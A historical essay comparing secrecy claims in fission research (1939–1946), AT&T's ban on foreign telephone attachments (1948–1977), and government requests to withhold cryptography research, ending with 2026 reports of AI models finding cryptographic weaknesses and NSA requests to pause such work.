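The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, the year he escaped from Nazi Germany to England. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists were unimpressed. The reactions Szilard had in mind would not have worked, and the physicists found secrecy alien to science.

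When news of fission arrived, Szilard was in New York without a job. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi thought caution meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real.

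On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was likely to try the same experiments. He warned of bombs and said he might cable later to propose a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on uranium but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

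The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publication. Once he learned of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

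Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf therefore cabled Halban with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington that worked on fission promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion but agreed to the plan.

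Joliot replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the American press had reported neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard answered that the February report concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot cabled back that he preferred to publish, and both his team and Columbia did so. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

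The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, released in 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that had slipped into the *Physical Review*. Weart, who drew on the team's papers and recollections, found more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and, like Bohr and Fermi, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. He and his colleagues did not expect every laboratory to keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also worried that others would publish first, and that without the credit they would struggle to raise money to develop nuclear power.

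The French estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off government-backed research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Joliot's team was among them, and left a sealed letter with the French Academy of Sciences, according to Europhysics News' *French atomic reactor* (2009). The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing.

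Szilard first withheld a paper of his own. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* an argument that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. By his own account, he planned to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Albert Einstein told the White House about the paper. Szilard then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He suggested to the government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet established their reputations should receive extra pay for withholding their work. The committee left censorship to the scientists.

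In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with the fission problem. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

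Voluntary secrecy had failed because it depended on authors recognising the danger in their own work. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got the journals to check papers instead. He had proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the US National Research Council, in April 1940 according to the Smyth Report, or about the beginning of June according to Weart. Editors sent doubtful papers on uranium to Breit, who usually circulated them among a subcommittee of six and told the editors its decision. The journals published papers judged harmless. A limited number of scientists could see the rest, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates so that the authors would get credit.

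Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission, about a year and a half before the country entered the war. Participation was voluntary, as it was in the system American cryptographers tried four decades later. In the interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit remembered some raised eyebrows and said he had left Szilard off the list of physicists he consulted because some people were prejudiced against Szilard.

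### The graphite measurement

The most famous result the physicists withheld concerned graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Heavy water does this well but was extremely scarce, while industry made graphite, a form of carbon, by the ton. In spring 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. Then George Pegram, the dean who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request, and Fermi complied. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes a postwar passage in which Fermi counted himself among the physicists who had "agreed privately" to delay publication, without mentioning how hard he had resisted.

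In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite in Heidelberg. They measured much higher neutron absorption than Fermi had, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable. The German programme turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That view gives great weight to Bothe's error, and Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, also blamed Bothe in a 1967 interview. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the wartime reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, and they disagree. They found that German and American physicists had used the same wrong value in their calculations, and that Fermi's encouraging result of 1940 was almost certainly due to experimental error. Bothe's graphite was too impure, but another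 German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the impurity within months, and the army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942. The army rejected graphite because it saw no practical way to make a purer kind while German industry was already short of the raw material.

If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth having, but it would not have helped them make it. They might have tried harder to make it if they had known this in 1940, before the shortages grew worse. But imports of the better American raw material had already ended that January, so the opportunity was small.

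Another explanation for the German failure is that Heisenberg wrongly calculated that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, an attack on the work of the historian Mark Walker, stresses this error. Historians still disagree about how much each factor mattered, so nobody can say with confidence that withholding the graphite figure kept a reactor or a bomb from Germany, though it did keep the figure from friendly scientists. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them.

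### What the silence gave away

Secrecy can also alert the people it is meant to keep uninformed. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. TIME reported openly during the war on the "voluntary censorship" of American journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

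Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than espionage. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to intelligence reports on British and American work that began arriving shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. Soviet physicists had also read the fission papers that came out before journals stopped publishing them. In his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov proposed military uses of atomic energy, drawing on papers published mostly abroad.

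Secrecy also lasted longer than its founders intended. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014) that control passed from individual physicists to the journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the army. The physicists had expected a temporary measure, and even military planners thought that most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. The *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024). But much of the secrecy around the bomb became permanent. Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist involved in declassification, reported a committee's view that hiding scientific information could not contribute to American security in the long term. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that physicists practised secrecy before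 the state did, and suggests that the government could classify AI research in a similar way.

### Patents and credit

Szilard applied for a British patent on a chain reaction in 1934, assigned it to the British Admiralty and asked for it to remain secret. Physicists in Britain suspected that he wanted to make money, but the assignment and the secrecy make that unlikely. Wellerstein told Grace that physicists of Szilard's generation used patents to control their work and to return any profits to research. He thinks Szilard filed this one to get the authorities to examine the idea and perhaps fund it. The patent described no workable bomb or reactor, since nobody yet knew of fission. In December 1938 Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw it, but he reversed the request a month later, after hearing about fission.

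Szilard did care about owning his inventions. *This Week in Nuclear History* (Wellerstein), an article on the French patents, mentions that he did not want to sign over his rights in the reactor he had designed with Fermi. He gave in only when General Leslie Groves, who ran the American effort to build the bomb, threatened to remove him from the project.

Joliot's openness had limits too. He published the findings that brought scientific credit but, much as a company might, patented the uses that might bring money. In early May 1939, less than two weeks after the second *Nature* paper, his team filed three patents. Two covered reactors and the third, according to Wellerstein, was explicitly about bombs. The patents belonged to France's public research fund, so the physicists were not simply enriching themselves. Joliot then went to Brussels to propose a partnership with Union Minière, the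 company that held the most important uranium mines, and it made eight tons of uranium oxide available to his team.

The American government's reasons for secrecy were also mixed. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who headed its wartime research, had the patent commissioner declare the French patent applications for reactors secret. Granting them would have made public how a reactor might work. But Wellerstein writes that Bush also did not want atomic energy under foreign control, and the secrecy order served both purposes. An American court rejected the applications in 1959 because they were too vague for anyone to build a reactor from them.

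### How the physicists fare on the six questions

The best evidence that Szilard's group was sincere is that it planned to share unpublished results with Columbia's closest competitor, the laboratory in Paris. The plan of March 1939 would have sent the results there directly, with the aim of keeping them from Germany. Scientists protecting a lead would have hidden their results from Paris first. The restrictions were also narrow, since the group asked only for a delay in printing, and Breit's subcommittee later let harmless papers through.

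Withholding papers hurt the physicists, but some more than others. A dated manuscript protected a claim to priority, and Fermi already had a Nobel Prize. Anderson had only a thesis, so he risked more. Szilard's reasons stayed the same. He warned of disaster in private letters in 1935, when he had no discovery to protect, and Weart notes that he later argued for open publication. In his cables, Joliot mentioned only the leak to the press, but his colleagues later recalled that credit and funding had mattered too.

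Informed people disagreed about the danger in 1939. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon, and they were right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of ordinary uranium. Opinion shifted in June 1940, as the French army collapsed. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but now felt that the United States was practically at war.

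Joliot's paper of April 1939 comes close to a test of publishing without precautions. It helped to start both the German programme, as Szilard had feared, and the British one. The German programme never produced a bomb, but the British programme's scientists persuaded American leaders in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

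## The Bell System keeps other companies' devices off its telephone lines, 1948 to 1977

The physicists who withheld fission papers stood to make little money by doing so, but the American telephone monopoly profited from its rule against connecting other companies' equipment to its lines. It defended the rule on safety grounds for decades. Independent engineers eventually examined the danger, and the government then replaced the rule with a narrower one, so the company's claims are easier to check than most.

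### The rule and what it was worth

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its local companies formed the Bell System, which ran the national long-distance network and most local service. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made almost all the telephone equipment in customers' homes and offices, according to the *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service. Customers generally rented their telephones from the Bell System.

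AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, barred customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the telephone company", even one that only clipped onto the handset. The company claimed the right to cut off service to any customer who used such a "foreign attachment". It said these devices could injure its workers, damage its equipment and worsen service for other callers. AT&T also argued that it could take responsibility for the whole system only if it controlled every part.

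The rule protected the rental business. In the 1970s, state regulators told a federal appeals court that they let telephone companies charge more than cost for extension phones and business equipment, and used the surplus to keep basic home service cheap. A dissent in the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) cites an estimate by the regulators' national association that letting customers connect their own equipment would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The association opposed the change, but its estimate gives some idea of the sums at stake.

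### A cup over the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup-like device that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and customers had put more than 125,000 into use. When the telephone companies warned sellers and users that the tariffs forbade it, some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the maker complained to the FCC.

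AT&T argued that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and that a distorted call was itself a harm, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry. The only physical effect it alleged was that people would leave the telephone off the hook more often because the cup was clumsy. The FCC called this "largely conjectural" and found that the device did not damage the network. But it found that a speaker who pressed the cup to the face for full privacy sounded somewhat distorted and up to 13 decibels fainter, which leaves about a twentieth of the power. The FCC judged that this harm to the public outweighed the benefit of privacy, and dismissed the complaint in December 1955, seven years after receiving it.

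A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America*, wrote that the device affected only the two people on the call. The telephone companies accepted customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece for privacy, which was at least as likely as the device to muffle the voice. Bazelon held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He also wrote that the procedure seemed "inherently unfair", because the telephone companies could sell equipment until the FCC stopped them, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

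### The Carterfone

In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to stop banning devices that did no harm. AT&T rewrote its tariff to allow harmless devices that served the customer's convenience, but the new tariff still banned devices that had a direct electrical connection to the network or that joined a telephone line to another communications system.

The second exclusion covered the Carterfone, which the Texas businessman Thomas Carter had sold since 1959. It let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. An operator placed an ordinary handset in the device's cradle, and the Carterfone passed the conversation between the two systems without a wired connection to the telephone line. Benton Institute's *Any lawful device* describes its use by supervisors in the Texas oil fields. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966, when the courts referred his antitrust suit against AT&T to the FCC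 for a ruling on the tariff.

The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone had no material adverse effect on the telephone system. He would still have kept the general ban on connecting other companies' devices, because he saw a risk of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". In June 1968 the commissioners disagreed with him about the ban. Commissioner Johnson (1968) wrote for them in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* that nobody had shown this risk to be substantial, and that AT&T could set reasonable technical standards if it wanted to keep out harmful devices.

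AT&T had also warned that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Johnson answered that AT&T could revise the standards as the network changed, and that owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them. The commissioners struck down the ban and ruled that it had been unlawful from the start. The examiner had partly excused AT&T because it had not known that the Carterfone was harmless. Johnson thought this irrelevant, since the company had barred the device "without regard to its effect upon the telephone system".

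### The rented protective device

AT&T's next tariffs took effect in January 1969. Customers could now buy equipment from anyone, but they had to connect it through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. The company also kept control of the equipment that sent dialling signals. According to FCC records, this could include the ordinary dial telephone. The FCC let the tariffs take effect without a formal investigation, and Johnson dissented.

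The new terms did open a market for modems, which let computers communicate over telephone lines. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I* mentions dozens of start-ups that saw a chance to sell them. The protective device also made engineering sense, because a barrier between the customer's equipment and the line can stop a dangerous voltage whatever its source.

But customers needed the device only for equipment they had not obtained from the telephone company. The Fourth Circuit noted that the telephone companies themselves bought a substantial share of their equipment from independent manufacturers. A telephone from one of those manufacturers could therefore connect directly to the line if the telephone company supplied it, but needed a protective device if the customer bought it elsewhere.

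### The Academy's engineers examine the danger

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the technical questions. Lewis Billig of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, led a panel with 14 other members. They included an assistant vice president of AT&T and a vice president of its research arm, Bell Laboratories, as well as people from Xerox and the computer maker Univac. The panel concluded in *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) that uncontrolled connection would harm the network.

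The most serious danger was to repair workers, as the panel explained in the chapter *Transmission and Protection Considerations*. Workers handled telephone wires with bare hands because gloves were too clumsy for splicing cables that held up to 2,700 pairs of wires. A faulty device could put 110-volt household current on one of those wires, which could kill a worker. The protectors already on telephone lines would usually not react to that current.

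A faulty device could also disturb other customers' calls, and its owner might not notice. Telephone cables keep conversations separate by electrically balancing the two wires of each pair. If a device grounded one wire, the leakage between pairs would grow by 20 decibels, or a hundredfold in power. If one wire in each of two pairs were grounded, it could grow by as much as 60 decibels, or a millionfold.

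Strong signals caused a similar problem on long-distance lines, which carried many calls together. AT&T limited the average signal reaching its local exchange to about a sixteenth of a milliwatt. People talking had no reason to exceed the limit, but modem users did, because a stronger signal reduced their errors. It also added noise to other people's calls. A tone near 2,600 hertz could disconnect a call or cause a billing error, because the network used that frequency to control its switches.

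The panel was less concerned about damage to equipment, because an excessive voltage would harm only the end of a single line. It also thought dangerous voltages from customers' devices were perhaps the easiest to guard against, because they entered at a known point.

The panel found two adequate forms of protection: AT&T's protective device, and a set of technical standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. Either could work alone, and the panel saw no technical reason why either would significantly restrict innovation. It left the choice to others because the decision involved economics and the structure of the industry.

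The panel's report is good evidence that Bell's engineers were sincere about the danger, because engineers from companies that wanted to connect their own products agreed with them. But the panel, which included representatives of AT&T and Bell Laboratories, also accepted that the network could be safe without AT&T's protective device.

### Registration and the lawsuits

In April 1975 the California Public Utilities Commission (1975) reached the same view about answering machines, modems and similar equipment. It found that certification protected the network adequately and should begin as soon as possible, with the protective device still available as an alternative.

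The FCC adopted a national registration programme in orders of 1975 and 1976. A manufacturer registered each model by showing that it met technical limits, and customers could then connect that model without renting anything from the telephone company. Customers could still connect unregistered equipment through a protective device. The programme also covered the telephone companies' own equipment, although the FCC exempted almost everything already in use. The FCC based the first technical rules largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, so the Bell System already had much of the information other manufacturers needed.

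Telephone companies and state regulators fought the change in court. Several states had planned to forbid customers from connecting their own equipment unless they used it only for interstate calls. Because people use the same telephone for local and long-distance calls, this would have amounted to a ban. The Fourth Circuit ruled in 1976 that federal policy overrode such state rules, and in 1977 it heard a challenge to registration itself.

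In that case, the challengers argued mostly about jurisdiction and money. Bell first estimated that complying would cost $350 million, then $94 million for the first year after the FCC simplified the programme. The challengers also predicted that customers would buy equipment instead of renting it, and that home telephone rates would have to rise. The majority answered that, by the companies' own account, the charges for protective devices only covered their cost, so the companies would lose nothing by giving up the charges. It added that the companies had not shown any fall in equipment sales since 1969, when customers gained the right to connect their own equipment.

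Judge Widener, dissenting, found it hard to see why customers would buy a telephone if they then had to rent protective circuitry that a company telephone did not need. He was warning that the companies' real losses lay ahead, but by the same reasoning, the required circuitry had shielded their telephone rentals from competition.

The majority upheld the programme, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as the Fourth Circuit's *Virginia State Corporation Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* records.

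### The network after 1977

Customers later connected modems, answering machines and cheap telephones from many manufacturers, and the network kept working. These devices may still have injured some workers and disrupted some calls. Measuring that would require counts of injuries and faults from before and after registration.

The danger had not gone away. In 1999 the FCC asked the industry whether it still needed technical rules at all, or whether telephone companies had exaggerated the potential harm. Both equipment makers and telephone companies wanted to keep the rules. A Texas consumer office explained that the market alone would not prevent such harm, because a faulty device disturbs other people's service but its maker does not pay for the trouble. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) still required approval for equipment that customers connected to the network.

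The FCC's rules guarded against electric shock to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing machines, and worse service for people who were not on the call. They did not cover worse service for the people on the call, the kind of harm for which the FCC had condemned the Hush-A-Phone.

### What AT&T's choices suggest about its motives

The strongest evidence against AT&T is that it could have tested other companies' devices or published its limits, but instead banned the devices without finding out whether they were harmful. AT&T wrote the rule itself and the FCC let it stand, so this was not quite regulatory capture. The company had some excuse for preferring its own protective device in 1969, when few outsiders understood how equipment affected the network. That excuse was weaker after the Academy's report in 1970. By the mid-1970s the telephone companies'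 own tariffs let some equipment connect without the device if its manufacturer followed an attestation procedure.

Litton Systems, a competing equipment maker, sued AT&T in 1976. According to the Second Circuit's *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Litton mainly argued that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith. After a five-month trial, a jury awarded Litton more than $90 million, which antitrust law tripled, and Judge Conner (1985) recalled entering a judgment of $276,774,729. The verdict supports the charge that AT&T's safety concerns were a cover, but another jury might have decided differently. When General Dynamics brought a similar suit, Judge Nordberg let AT&T contest again the issues it had lost against Litton.

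AT&T gave up nothing by keeping competitors out, and its arguments for doing so changed. It defended the ban on technical grounds in 1950 and 1968, but by 1977 the telephone companies were arguing about lost revenue. Legal tactics may explain part of the change, since judges rarely overrule a regulator on engineering. The revenue also helped pay for cheap home service, which state regulators wanted to protect, so greed was not the only reason to defend that revenue.

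Informed people with no stake in telephone rentals agreed with AT&T that the danger was real, but did not agree that only its own equipment could protect against it. The company was probably sincere about the hazard, and its engineers had good reason to worry. It is much harder to believe that AT&T would have banned a plastic cup or a radio cradle if it had not rented out telephones.

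## Cryptography research and requests for secrecy, 1975 to 2026

Engineers could test AT&T's safety claims by connecting a device and measuring what happened. Claims about cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, are harder to test because the organisation that knows most about the danger can also benefit from other people's weak codes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government communications and eavesdrops on foreign ones. When it asks researchers to keep an attack secret, it may want to protect the public or to keep using the attack itself.

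### Why a published weakness can both harm and help

A cipher uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Related methods let a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website, or a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that commerce, personal privacy and digital identity depend on such methods.

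Publishing a weakness in a common cipher informs criminals and spies along with everybody else. Replacing the cipher can take years, because banks, browser developers and chip makers all have to change their products. Even then, an eavesdropper who stored old messages may be able to read them.

Keeping a weakness secret is also risky, because users who don't know about it have no reason to switch ciphers, and someone else may find it and use it against them. Designers may also repeat the mistake in new ciphers. They normally publish a cipher and keep only the keys secret, because they trust a cipher only after many specialists have tried and failed to break it. A common compromise for software is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and publishes after an agreed delay. But a weakness in a standard cipher affects thousands of manufacturers at once.

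### IBM keeps its design reasons secret

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, a US government agency, asked the public for a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified data. The security specialist Bruce Schneier recounts in *The Legacy of DES* that the bureau received only one serious proposal, from IBM. The bureau published the proposal in 1975 and adopted it the next year as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which companies also used because they had nothing else.

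IBM consulted the NSA while designing DES. The published standard contained the whole cipher, including tables of numbers that help scramble the message, but neither IBM nor the NSA explained how IBM had chosen the numbers. According to Schneier, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse the cipher, and the agency had altered it and cut the key to less than half its earlier length. A declassified internal NSA history describes the final 56-bit length as a compromise between the 64 bits IBM wanted and the 48 the agency wanted.

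Critics objected to both the short key and the unexplained tables. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day, which meant a government could afford to break DES. Critics also suspected that the tables hid a weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

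The bureau answered that DES was strong enough for its expected life and that it would review the standard every five years. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that officials knew how to lengthen the key by applying the cipher three times but did not stress this in public. In 1978 a US Senate committee reported that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but it kept the full study classified, so sceptics could not check the finding.

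Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers. Several other ciphers proved weak against it, but DES resisted it surprisingly well, and most changes to the tables in DES made it weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, disclosed that the team had known about the method since 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed the method and weakened the "competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography.

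The unexplained tables had therefore made DES stronger. Coppersmith was defending his own team's work, but Biham and Shamir had already measured the cipher's resistance independently. Their results did not rule out some other hidden weakness, though researchers have not found one in decades of further study. The critics were right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine that found a DES key in under three days.

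Because IBM kept a major discovery secret, Biham and Shamir got the credit for it. The secrecy also exposed DES to years of suspicion, and designers elsewhere did not know to guard against the method IBM had found. FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese telephone company introduced in 1987, turned out to be vulnerable to that method, which IBM had by then known for 13 years.

### The NSA and the universities

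While critics were arguing about DES, university researchers were learning enough about cryptography to worry the NSA. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secret key over a line that others can overhear. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose members were about to discuss such work at a conference. He warned that presenting or publishing cryptography papers without a licence could be illegal, because American export law treated cryptography as a weapon.

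Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own, but his letter still frightened people. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs recounts in *Keeping Secrets* (2014) that a Stanford lawyer thought the university could defend Hellman in court but worried that a long case would hurt the careers of two students who planned to speak. Hellman presented their papers while the students stood silently beside him. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had offered to mail copies of their paper on a new public-key method to anyone who asked. They delayed the mailing for months while the university took legal advice.

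In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional. But a 1951 law also lets the patent office forbid inventors to discuss an invention if a government agency says disclosure would harm national security.

In April 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for discussing his own research. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. A group of inventors led by Carl Nicolai received a secrecy order covering a cheap voice scrambler, and the government did not withdraw it until October.

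In January 1979 Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since July 1977, took the unusual step of arguing the agency's case in a public speech. He warned that open discussion of cryptography could damage both of the NSA's jobs by helping foreign governments protect their own messages and attack American ones. He wanted academics to talk with the agency about limits, and he thought the government might need new legal powers if they could not agree.

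### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group rejected compulsory censorship and recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. If an author disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise both sides. The author could still publish against the committee's advice.

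The system relied on consent, as Breit's wartime committee for fission papers had. But Breit's fellow physicists feared a German bomb themselves, whereas many of the cryptographers distrusted the agency they would be submitting their work to.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that businesses and private citizens needed good cryptography, which required open research, and that restraints would drive able people out of the field. He thought the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of everyone else. He also worried that a voluntary system would make compulsory review easier to introduce later.

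The review did little to slow the field. Some authors sent in papers, others ignored the request, and the agency asked for few changes. In the year of the group's report, cryptographers began holding an annual conference in California, which grew into one of the field's main meetings.

Companies could be easier to persuade than professors. In 1989 Xerox asked the NSA about a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman in 1977. The agency asked Xerox not to publish the paper, and the company withheld it. The programmer John Gilmore then obtained a copy and posted it online, which ended the effort to keep it secret.

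Decades later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that in hindsight he would have worried less about losing intelligence and more about how quickly good encryption could protect American companies from theft.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Another unexplained choice by the NSA caused suspicion for more than twenty years. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography, relies on a mathematical curve that all users share. The NSA supplied curves for a standard adopted in 2000, along with the "seeds", long numbers that a public procedure had used to generate the curves. Anyone could repeat the procedure to check that a seed produced the right curve, but the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. It could in principle have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

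People had grounds to suspect the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants in another standard, a random number generator promoted by the NSA, could have kept a way to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the case that the NSA had deliberately kept such a method, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

An NSA employee recalled that the curve seeds came from a joke phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for finding it. People spent years guessing phrases without success.

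Outsiders can test any proposed origin of the seeds by repeating the process and checking whether it produces the published values. If the process left the NSA little room to choose, a planted weakness would be much less plausible, because the agency would have had to try an enormous number of seeds to find a rare weak curve. But this would not rule out a weakness common enough to find in a few tries, or one that all elliptic curves share.

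### AI finds weaknesses in codes people use

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which presented two new weaknesses that researchers had found using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One was in the signature scheme HAWK, and the other was in a reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither result affected systems in use.

Outsiders could check these results, one more easily than the other. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that anyone can run the code for an attack that takes a few hours and see whether it works. A claim to have made an impractical attack somewhat faster is harder to test. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts may still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real cipher.

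Other findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

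*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces the confusing series of warnings that the public heard. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, citing different discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it privately. The same day, the government announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

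Newspapers then reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. The agency was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see important findings first.

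Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

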